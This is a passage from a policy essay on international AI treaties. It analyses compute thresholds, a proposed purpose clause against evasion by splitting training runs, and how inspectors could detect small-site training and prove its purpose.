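Article IV is better read as removing only the duty to seek approval, because it covers oversight and approval but not legality. The research rules in Article VIII also have no compute minimum, so a run below 10^22 FLOP can already be illegal if it is part of forbidden research. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this doubt for Schedule 1 chemicals by putting the one-tonne limit and the purpose test in the same paragraph. The institute's drafters could do the same by adding "subject to Article I".

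With present methods, the answer would rarely matter. Suppose a developer wants a model that needs 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it in pieces of 9 × 10^21, passing the weights from one cluster of 16 H100s to the next. At half the chips' rated speed, each piece takes about 13 days, so the 356 pieces take nearly 13 years in sequence. To go faster, the developer would have to link the clusters, but the draft treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster, which the owner must register. Article I would add little even if it applied, because a developer who wants a better commercial model is not trying to build a system that could destroy humanity.

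The free zone would become dangerous if methods improved enough for 10^22 FLOP to produce a model worth banning. Only Article I and the research rules would then restrict such training, and Article I would apply only if its definition covered that model.

#### The presumption about aims

Article II also requires the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it is "not explicitly authorized" and is "in violation of the limits described in Article IV". An inspector who finds a hidden training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore does not have to prove what it was for.

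A developer's aim matters because Article XII of the annotated treaty lets governments take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". These actions can include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on AI hardware. Without the presumption, nearly every developer could say it only wanted to build a product.

But the presumption applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not help when a developer has broken no limit. An approved run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP meets neither condition. A run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP has no authorisation but does not need any. The presumption may help with an unreported run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which needs approval under Article IV, though a defender could argue that a duty to seek approval is not one of the article's "limits".

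The draft does deal well with the four data centres that each train the same model for 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the second centre is continuing the first centre's run, the total is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the main limit. If it is starting a new run, that run is post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The developer is in breach either way, so the presumption applies.

A more careful developer could follow a first run of 9 × 10^23 with ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each. That would double the total compute, and the draft has no rule for adding the post-training runs together. But each one would need approval, which inspectors could refuse if they noticed the pattern.

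Where the presumption does apply, it is too harsh. The parties must assume that a company that exceeds the limit by 10% intends to build an AI capable of killing everyone, and the draft gives the company no way to show otherwise. A fairer version would let the developer rebut the presumption. It would also be more useful if it covered concealment, because anyone who hides chips or lies about a training run should have to explain why, even if the run is below every limit.

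#### Dispersing chips

Article V comes closest to the American ban on structuring. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to register large clusters, or to keep a set of chips from counting as a large cluster. Smaller groups of chips can stay unregistered only if nobody rotates them among sites "to defeat monitoring" or uses them for prohibited training.

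An owner who splits a cluster of 160 H100s into ten groups of 16 to avoid registration would breach this rule, but one who sells half the chips to pay debts would not. The rule is less clear about someone who buys 160 new chips and installs them in ten places from the start, because that owner never had a cluster to break up. The rule refers to chips that "would have been classified" as a cluster, which may be enough to cover this case.

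The rule concerns where the chips are, so a government does not have to show that anyone wanted to build superintelligence, or even that anyone trained a model. It is the most practical purpose clause in the draft, but it does not address an efficient model that a developer trains openly at a registered site.

For that case, Scher and colleagues rely on the list of approved methods. A developer who uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP and an unapproved new technique breaks the agreement, regardless of what the developer intended or how the model turns out. Inspectors can check this more easily than purpose because they see the training code. The drawback is that every useful new method above 10^22 FLOP has to wait for permission, even one that would improve only protein models.

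### Other drafts

Most other proposals have no purpose clause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. The campaign group PauseAI would also cover models whose capabilities it expects to exceed GPT-4's, an OpenAI model from 2023. Expecting a model to have certain capabilities before training it is close to aiming for them, but PauseAI warns that this capability threshold may be hard to enforce.

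*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft by Miotti (2023), would forbid AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A separate paragraph, with no compute limit, would forbid the development and use of human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems". That paragraph would cover a small, efficient training run that produced such a system. But because this ban depends on what the system is rather than what its developer intends, it is hard to say when an ordinary training run becomes "development" of a forbidden system. The draft mentions attempts only in its reporting rules, which require governments to tell the UN Security Council about anyone they suspect of trying to build a highly dangerous system. Its definition of human-level AI is also loose enough that the best models of 2026 arguably meet it.

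Bills in national parliaments now use similar definitions. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. The wording on modification is worth copying because it stops a developer from leaving a model one easy modification short of the threshold. Anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

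The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements with the same aim. When its sponsors announced it, Axios reported that it was unclear how much support it would get (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the British government to back a superintelligence ban, but it has already refused, according to Stan (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

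The closest parallel to the general purpose criterion is in Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which is about US security policy rather than a treaty. They argue that compute limits are easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm they are supposed to prevent. Their example is a January 2025 US rule on exports of chips and models. Within four months, a new administration announced it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy rather than disputing the risks.

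Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause harm, to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to help materially with either. Intent is hard to prove, so the capability test covers, for instance, a system that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer claims to want. Meeting either test is enough, just as either a bad intention or an unsuitable quantity makes a stock of chemicals a weapon.

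However, the types-and-quantities test compares a stock with its holder's claimed purpose, and Gupta and Reddie's capability test does not. A program that writes attacks on unknown software flaws would count as weaponised even if a company used it only to test its own products. The definition also applies to a finished system, so it would not stop a training run halfway.

AI proposals that cite the Chemical Weapons Convention tend to draw on parts other than the general purpose criterion, the part most relevant to AI. No published proposal for an AI treaty seems to adopt the criterion by name. Scher and colleagues use the convention as a precedent for declarations, inspections and controls on transfers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the OPCW's institutions and its challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues,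 draws on the convention's supply controls and inspections, and describes chemical weapons themselves as "not dual-use", unlike the ingredients and equipment for making them. That description overlooks chlorine, which has civilian uses but counts as a chemical weapon under the criterion when it is intended for prohibited purposes.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any treaty or proposal. It is written for an agreement that also bans training above 10^24 FLOP and counts all the compute used to produce a model's weights.

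> **Illustrative purpose clause**
>
> 1. No Party shall train an AI model, at any scale, with the aim of giving it a capability listed in the Annex, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. A developer has this aim if it wants the capability or knows that the training is likely to produce it.
> 2. No Party shall divide, disguise or conceal training to avoid a limit in this Agreement, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Staying below a limit is not in itself a breach.
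> 3. A developer that uses more than 10^22 FLOP for training in a year shall declare the purpose of that training. If the developer's chips, compute, data or methods do not fit that purpose and the developer cannot explain why, the Parties may presume a breach of paragraph 1.
> 4. A developer that discovers a listed capability in a model shall stop training the model and report the capability at once.

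Paragraph 3 is a version of the types-and-quantities test. Paragraph 4 deals with accidents, which a ban on aims would otherwise miss.

The annex would have to describe testable capabilities, such as completing AI research projects of a certain length and difficulty without human help, rather than "superintelligence". These would also have to exceed what existing models can do, unless governments wanted to stop anyone from updating those models. Both versions of the institute's draft let the director-general change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. The parties could use the same procedure to add a capability to the annex.

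In the first case, a company needs 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general-purpose model and divides the work among four data centres. The fourth centre ends up well above the numeric limit, and paragraph 2 adds a charge against whoever planned the division. If inspectors found the plan while the first centre was still training, that charge could apply before the total passed 10^24.

The requirement of purpose also protects parties that did not intend to evade a limit. If the first data centre belongs to a separate firm that trained a lawful model and sold it in good faith, neither the firm nor its government has divided training to avoid a limit.

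Paragraph 2 is most useful when each centre trains a new model on the outputs of the previous one. The models share no weights, so the compute count starts again with each run. A single plan still connects the four runs, but the clause fails without evidence of that plan.

Suppose that twelve universities, each with 16 H100s, link their clusters over the internet to train a protein model. Running at half their rated speed, the chips would reach 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a little over three months. To an outsider, this would look like an attempt to hide a large run. The institute's draft would treat the linked chips as one cluster of 192, which the universities could not lawfully keep outside a monitored facility.

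Under the illustrative clause, the universities have to declare their purpose but can proceed. They are not aiming at a listed capability, and they use twelve sites because their chips are there. Inspectors could compare the declared purpose with the training data, and if half of the data was computer code, the universities would have to explain why. If the model needed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the numeric ban would apply despite the model's harmless purpose. The universities would then need an exemption of the kind that the institute's draft allows for medical technology and other safe uses.

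In the last case, a company uses a new method to train a model openly at one site with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and expects it to be as good as a model that took 10^26 FLOP a few years earlier. The company has not evaded anything, so only paragraph 1 can apply. If the company plans, in its research plan, to build a system that can do AI research by itself, it is in breach from the first day of training. If it wants a better programming assistant and has no reason to expect more, it is in breach only if it discovers that the model can do AI research by itself and then keeps training or fails to report it.

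Many real developers would fall between these cases, hoping for a capability without being sure it will appear. Paragraph 1 covers them because they want the capability, but they would have good reason to keep that hope out of their documents. The institute's list of approved methods would stop this run more reliably. Paragraph 1 would matter more if the company needed only 9 × 10^21 FLOP, because the list does not apply below 10^22 FLOP.

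### Vagueness, chilled research and selective accusation

A developer can calculate whether a run will exceed 10^24 FLOP, but not whether officials will think it "aimed" at something. Scher and colleagues defend numeric limits partly because they prevent disputes over what words mean. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, finds "moral clarity but practical difficulty" in pre-emptive bans and questions whether the law can easily define, in computational terms, how closely a system resembles a human mind. Justice Scalia's complaint in *Bond*, that people could no longer tell from the law what it forbade, would also apply to a purpose clause.

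Listing testable capabilities would remove some of the vagueness, which is a good reason to avoid the institute's definition of superintelligence. Drafters can also let developers ask whether their purposes are allowed. Under Article VIII of the institute's draft, a research division answers researchers' questions about what the agreement restricts, and it could answer these questions too. A developer that described its plans fully, got a favourable answer and kept to those plans should then be safe from a later charge. The remaining doubt would mostly affect developers working close to a listed capability, and it is reasonable to expect them to ask.

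Researchers might still avoid useful work for fear of being accused. Safety researchers are especially exposed because they sometimes train a model to behave dangerously to study it. Gupta and Reddie observe that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with compute rules, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. A duty to explain one's purpose would probably also weigh more heavily on these smaller groups. An exemption for approved safety work and a deadline for answering questions would help. The annotated treaty's rule that silence for 30 days counts as approval is a decent model, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes.

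The alternatives could discourage research more than a purpose clause would. The annotated treaty restricts any improvement in the efficiency of frontier models, whatever its purpose. A purpose clause would allow most of that work, but this is an advantage only if the clause replaces some of the research restrictions. The institute would want both, because it thinks better methods would eventually make the compute limits useless.

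Selective accusation is the most serious of the three objections. Any large data centre could serve a forbidden aim, so a government could easily accuse a rival, as Russia did over the Ukrainian laboratories, and overlook the same conduct by an ally. The November 2025 version of the institute's draft would make this worse. Its council decides on challenge inspections by consensus, and at first the United States and China would be the only members, so each could block an inspection of itself, while other countries could not. The 15-member council in the annotated treaty is fairer, since a majority can order an inspection of anyone.

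Drafters can reduce the damage by limiting what an accusation leads to. Article XI of the annotated treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. A dispute that is only about purpose should start there and go on to an inspection if the answer is poor, but it should not be enough to justify force. Article XII requires only "credible evidence" of an aim and has the council review the attack afterwards, so a government could bomb a data centre because of what it believed the owner was planning. A safer rule would allow Protective Actions only after inspectors had confirmed a breach of a numeric limit or the accused government had refused an inspection.

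## Finding sub-threshold training and proving its purpose

After the Salisbury poisoning, governments argued about who had used the nerve agent, not about its purpose. A dispute over AI training would usually be about purpose. Inspectors who find a room full of chips can generally learn who owns it, but the chips look the same whether the owner is training a forbidden model or using them to analyze hospital scans.

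To enforce a purpose clause, someone has to discover the training and then show what it was for. Daley calls a hidden cluster a detection problem and a run spread among several firms a problem of accounting and attribution. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run, let alone what the run is meant to produce.

### Finding the chips

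AI chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced to owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

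Satellites are little help in finding small sites, because a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outside signature. Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. The first lead to a small site would probably come from a sales record or a person.

### Forty sites

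Suppose that an agency checking sales records finds forty sites, each with the computing power of 15 H100s. The agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute requires registration only above 16, so nobody had to report them. An H100 can do 990 teraFLOP per second, or 9.9 × 10^14 operations. If the chips run for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of that speed, each site performs:

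15 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The forty sites together perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the amount at which the institute's draft would ban a training run. But this computation may have been split among several runs, or may not have been training at all. The table lists four explanations for this total and applies the draft's numeric limits and the illustrative purpose clause to each.

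| What the sites did | Numeric limits | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Forty hospitals used an existing model to read scans | No training, so no training limit applies | No breach |
| Forty universities each trained a small model of their own | Each run needed approval, but none was banned | No breach if they declared their purposes honestly |
| One company trained a single protein model across all the sites | Over the ban, unless the company had an exemption | No breach, unless the company chose forty sites to avoid a limit |
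| One company trained forty models to combine into a system with a forbidden capability | Each run needed approval, but none was banned | Breach |

The numeric limits treat the universities and the last company identically. Only the company's aim makes its training illegal.

Sales records alone would not even show that the total was 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because they give the chips' capacity but not how long or how hard the chips ran. If the chips ran for 40 days instead of 100, the total would be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the ban's threshold even if all forty sites were training the same model.

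The types-and-quantities test becomes useful once the owner says what the chips were for. Suppose one company owns all forty sites and declares that it uses them to answer customers' questions with a model that has 70 billion weights. Running such a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, 2 × 10^24 FLOP would process about 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. If a question and its answer together average 1,500 tokens, that is about 100 million questions a day.

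If the company has ten million customers who each ask ten questions a day, its compute fits the declared use. If it has 100,000 such customers, their questions account for only 1% of the compute, and inspectors should ask what the rest was used for. The estimate is rough because models differ and real services waste computing power, so a gap of two or three times would mean little, but a gap of a hundred times needs an explanation.

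Other facts could point either way:

- Activity that rises and falls with the customers' working day fits a question-answering service. Constant activity day and night fits training better, though a company might process documents overnight.
- Forty locations make sense for a hospital group that has to keep patients' records on site. They are harder to explain for a company whose customers all use the same website.
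- Regular exchanges of updates to one set of weights would be strong evidence that the sites were training a model together. They would not show what the model was for.

### Evidence of purpose

Sales records and chip registers can link sites. If one buyer supplied the chips for all forty sites in the same month, the sites are less likely to be unrelated. The annotated treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires governments to keep a register of large clusters and update it every 90 days. The register must include the location, type and serial number of the chips and the connections between them. The forty sites would be too small to appear in it, so the agency would depend on governments' looser duty to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and detect new large clusters.

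Financial records show more about a company's purpose, because they also cover its income and other spending. At 2025 prices, the chips at the forty sites would cost roughly $19 million. A company that spends that much to answer customers' questions should have paying customers, or at least a plan to find some. If it has neither, but has bought large amounts of training data and hired researchers, its declaration looks doubtful.

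Rahman recommends auditing organisations suspected of undisclosed computing purchases, and compares this to how investigators detect structured cash deposits. But of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence, while seven include a register of chip locations. That is a poor balance for a treaty with a purpose clause, since a register does not show what the chips' owner is trying to achieve.

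A declared workload is the operator's own account of what its chips did. It commits the operator to claims that others can check, but does not prove the purpose of the work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that besides rerunning parts of the work, a verifier could use separate devices to record the data passing between chips or the power they draw. These recordings would help show whether the chips did more work than the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of compute use, but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips.

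These methods could eventually show an inspector which data and code went into a model. That would settle some disputes about purpose, such as whether a declared protein model is really one. It would help less with a general-purpose model, because much of the same text and code could go into either a lawful assistant or a system meant to do AI research by itself.

Measurements of power use are much less informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses twenty ways to monitor or control computing hardware, points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Programs that also look at network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but those results come from cooperative settings.

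When violations are rare, even a program that is 95% accurate can flag more innocent clusters than guilty ones. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 small clusters, of which forty are secretly training a model. If the program is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it will flag 38 of the forty, along with 498 clusters that are doing other work. Even a correct flag shows only that a cluster is training a model, not what the model is for.

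Whistleblowers are probably the best source of evidence about a training run's purpose, because they may have heard the plan from the people who made it. The annotated treaty protects anyone who reports "actual, attempted, or planned violations" in good faith, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them, and requires governments to offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should be able to read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and should meet verifiers regularly. An engineer could then tell verifiers whether the declared purpose is the real one.

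An engineer can report the purpose of a training run only if they know it, and many junior scientists at Biopreparat did not know the purpose of their work. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against governments. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

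Intelligence agencies can also learn about a plan directly, from an informant or an intercepted message, without the developer's cooperation. This evidence is harder to use in public because a government may refuse to reveal its source, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty checking such claims. Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories would give other governments reason to be cautious about them.

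The table shows which of these sources an AI agreement could draw on today.

| Evidence | Exists now | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers' records, trade data, public estimates of ownership | An international register, chips that report their location |
| Money | Company accounts, bank records, national investigators | Routine use of such records to check an AI treaty |
| Workloads | Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Meters built into chips, reruns in jointly trusted data centres |
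| Whistleblowers | Programmes in other fields, such as finance | An international programme for AI training |
| Intelligence | National agencies | A treaty office to collect and compare their reports |
| Inspections | Inspections under other arms control treaties | Inspections under an AI treaty |

Ansari finds that the technical measures a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, but the forty sites have the equivalent of only 600 H100s. For cases that small, the agency would have to rely mostly on records and people.

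### How much proof is enough

A treaty could demand direct proof of intent, such as a research plan, a message or a witness. This standard protects innocent developers best, and it is the right one for sending someone to prison. But it would let most violators escape if they were careful about what they wrote down.

An agency could instead infer intent from circumstances. UN inspectors did this from Iraq's imports of bacterial nutrients, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith did it from a stockpile of tear-gas shells.

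International law accepts proof by inference. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania's control of the area did not by itself prove that it knew about them, or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim can rarely collect evidence on another country's territory, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference, provided the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

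The same reasoning would apply to the forty sites. Possession of the chips proves nothing about purpose. Common ownership, a false declaration, shared weights and a lack of customers might together leave no believable explanation except a hidden training run. To prove that the run was aimed at a listed capability, though, the agency would need more specific evidence, such as the tests the developer used to measure progress. If the developer repeatedly tested whether its model could complete AI research projects, it was probably interested in that capability.

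Under a rebuttable presumption, like the one in the illustrative clause, the agency proves certain basic facts and the developer then has to explain them. In the example with 100,000 customers, the agency would show that their questions account for 1% of the compute. The developer might answer that it used the other 99% to translate a national library, and produce the translations. If the explanation fits the facts, the presumption should no longer apply, even if the agency remains suspicious for other reasons.

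This presumption is reasonable because the developer has the records. But it is hard on small groups with poor records and on companies that would have to reveal a trade secret to clear themselves. The presumption should therefore apply only when the mismatch is large, and developers should be able to give their explanation in confidence.

Developers may also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and that a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. Making refusal a separate offence is safer, because the agency can then punish obstruction without claiming to know what the developer was hiding.

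The annotated treaty goes further at declared facilities, where the operator must switch off its chips if the agency cannot be sure that they are not doing prohibited work. The operator then loses the use of the chips even though nobody has accused it of anything. That may be tolerable for a few large data centres under permanent monitoring, but as a general rule it would let the agency close a university's cluster because the agency's own methods were inadequate.

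The standard of proof could rise with the severity of the consequences. Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous evidence that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. A presumption is enough for the early steps, but a formal finding that a government broke the treaty should require circumstances that leave no other reasonable explanation.

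Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous violations, to deter a government from committing many small ones. Such penalties are hard to justify when only the purpose is in dispute, because an innocent developer may be unable to remove all doubt about it.

### Inspections at short notice

Under the annotated treaty, the agency could conduct a challenge inspection of a suspected site when it had "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any party could request an inspection, and the agency's own analysts could prompt one. A majority of the Executive Council, eight of its 15 members, would have to approve it. The country would then have 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials could watch it and inspect people and vehicles leaving.

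Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are easier to start, but governments went decades without using them. Letting analysts prompt an inspection might help, because no government would have to make the accusation alone. The draft would also get inspectors inside faster than the Convention's rules, which can keep them at the perimeter for days.

The inspected government and the government that called for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people. Without a list agreed in advance, an argument over names could use up the 24 hours.

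The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless a majority of the council changes the number. If each of the forty sites counted as a separate inspection, inspecting them all would take two years. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network, and notes that evidence from a single site can expose the rest. The simplest solution is to count as one inspection all the sites that appear linked.

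Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia conducted on each other's territory, which he puts at 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. These inspections are evidence that rivals can accept short-notice visits, but weaker evidence that inspectors could establish the purpose of an activity, because they went to declared military sites to check weapons whose purpose nobody disputed.

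No technical calculation produces the number 20, and the draft describes its figures as guesses. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

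Inspectors would learn more from training code, data, saved copies of the model, test results and separate interviews with staff than from counting chips, which would add little to what they knew from sales records. This evidence would also reveal a company's most valuable secrets, so how much a government will let inspectors see depends partly on what else the chips are used for.

### Nearer to chemistry or to biology

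The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether governments can agree to control it. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also deeply embedded in industry and the armed forces, a closer look exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Daley applies their argument to computing. Fixed missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from ordinary industry, while biotechnology is hard to recognise and hard to separate. He writes that a large AI cluster "sits uneasily between the cases".

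Chemistry also falls between them. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and its products are used throughout industry, but chemical weapons had a fairly narrow role in most armies. An inspector at a pesticide plant could learn trade secrets but not much about a country's other weapons. Governments have accepted routine inspections for chemicals but never for biology, so it matters whether AI is more like chemistry or biology.

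There is a good case for comparing AI training to chemical weapons rather than biological ones. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a building to house them. Chips come from a few manufacturers and cannot multiply like germs, so tracking quantities is useful. Training also takes time, which gives inspectors a chance to intervene before the model is finished.

The case for comparing AI training to biology starts with the chips' many uses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even the tools for making DNA. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who study it could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.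 They would also have nothing to sample.

Daley proposes monitoring that gives inspectors only the facts they need and lets the inspected side check what they collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail, and suggest that governments regulate how they use it rather than what they possess. But a rule about use would come too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and training runs are easier to observe than the military software Vaynman and Volpe have in mind.

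Large-scale training is more like chemical production, because inspectors can find the building, count the chips and compare them with the declared use. The resemblance weakens as dangerous models need less compute, because a site with 15 chips looks like any other server room. A finished model is more like a biological agent, since anyone who has the weights can copy them.
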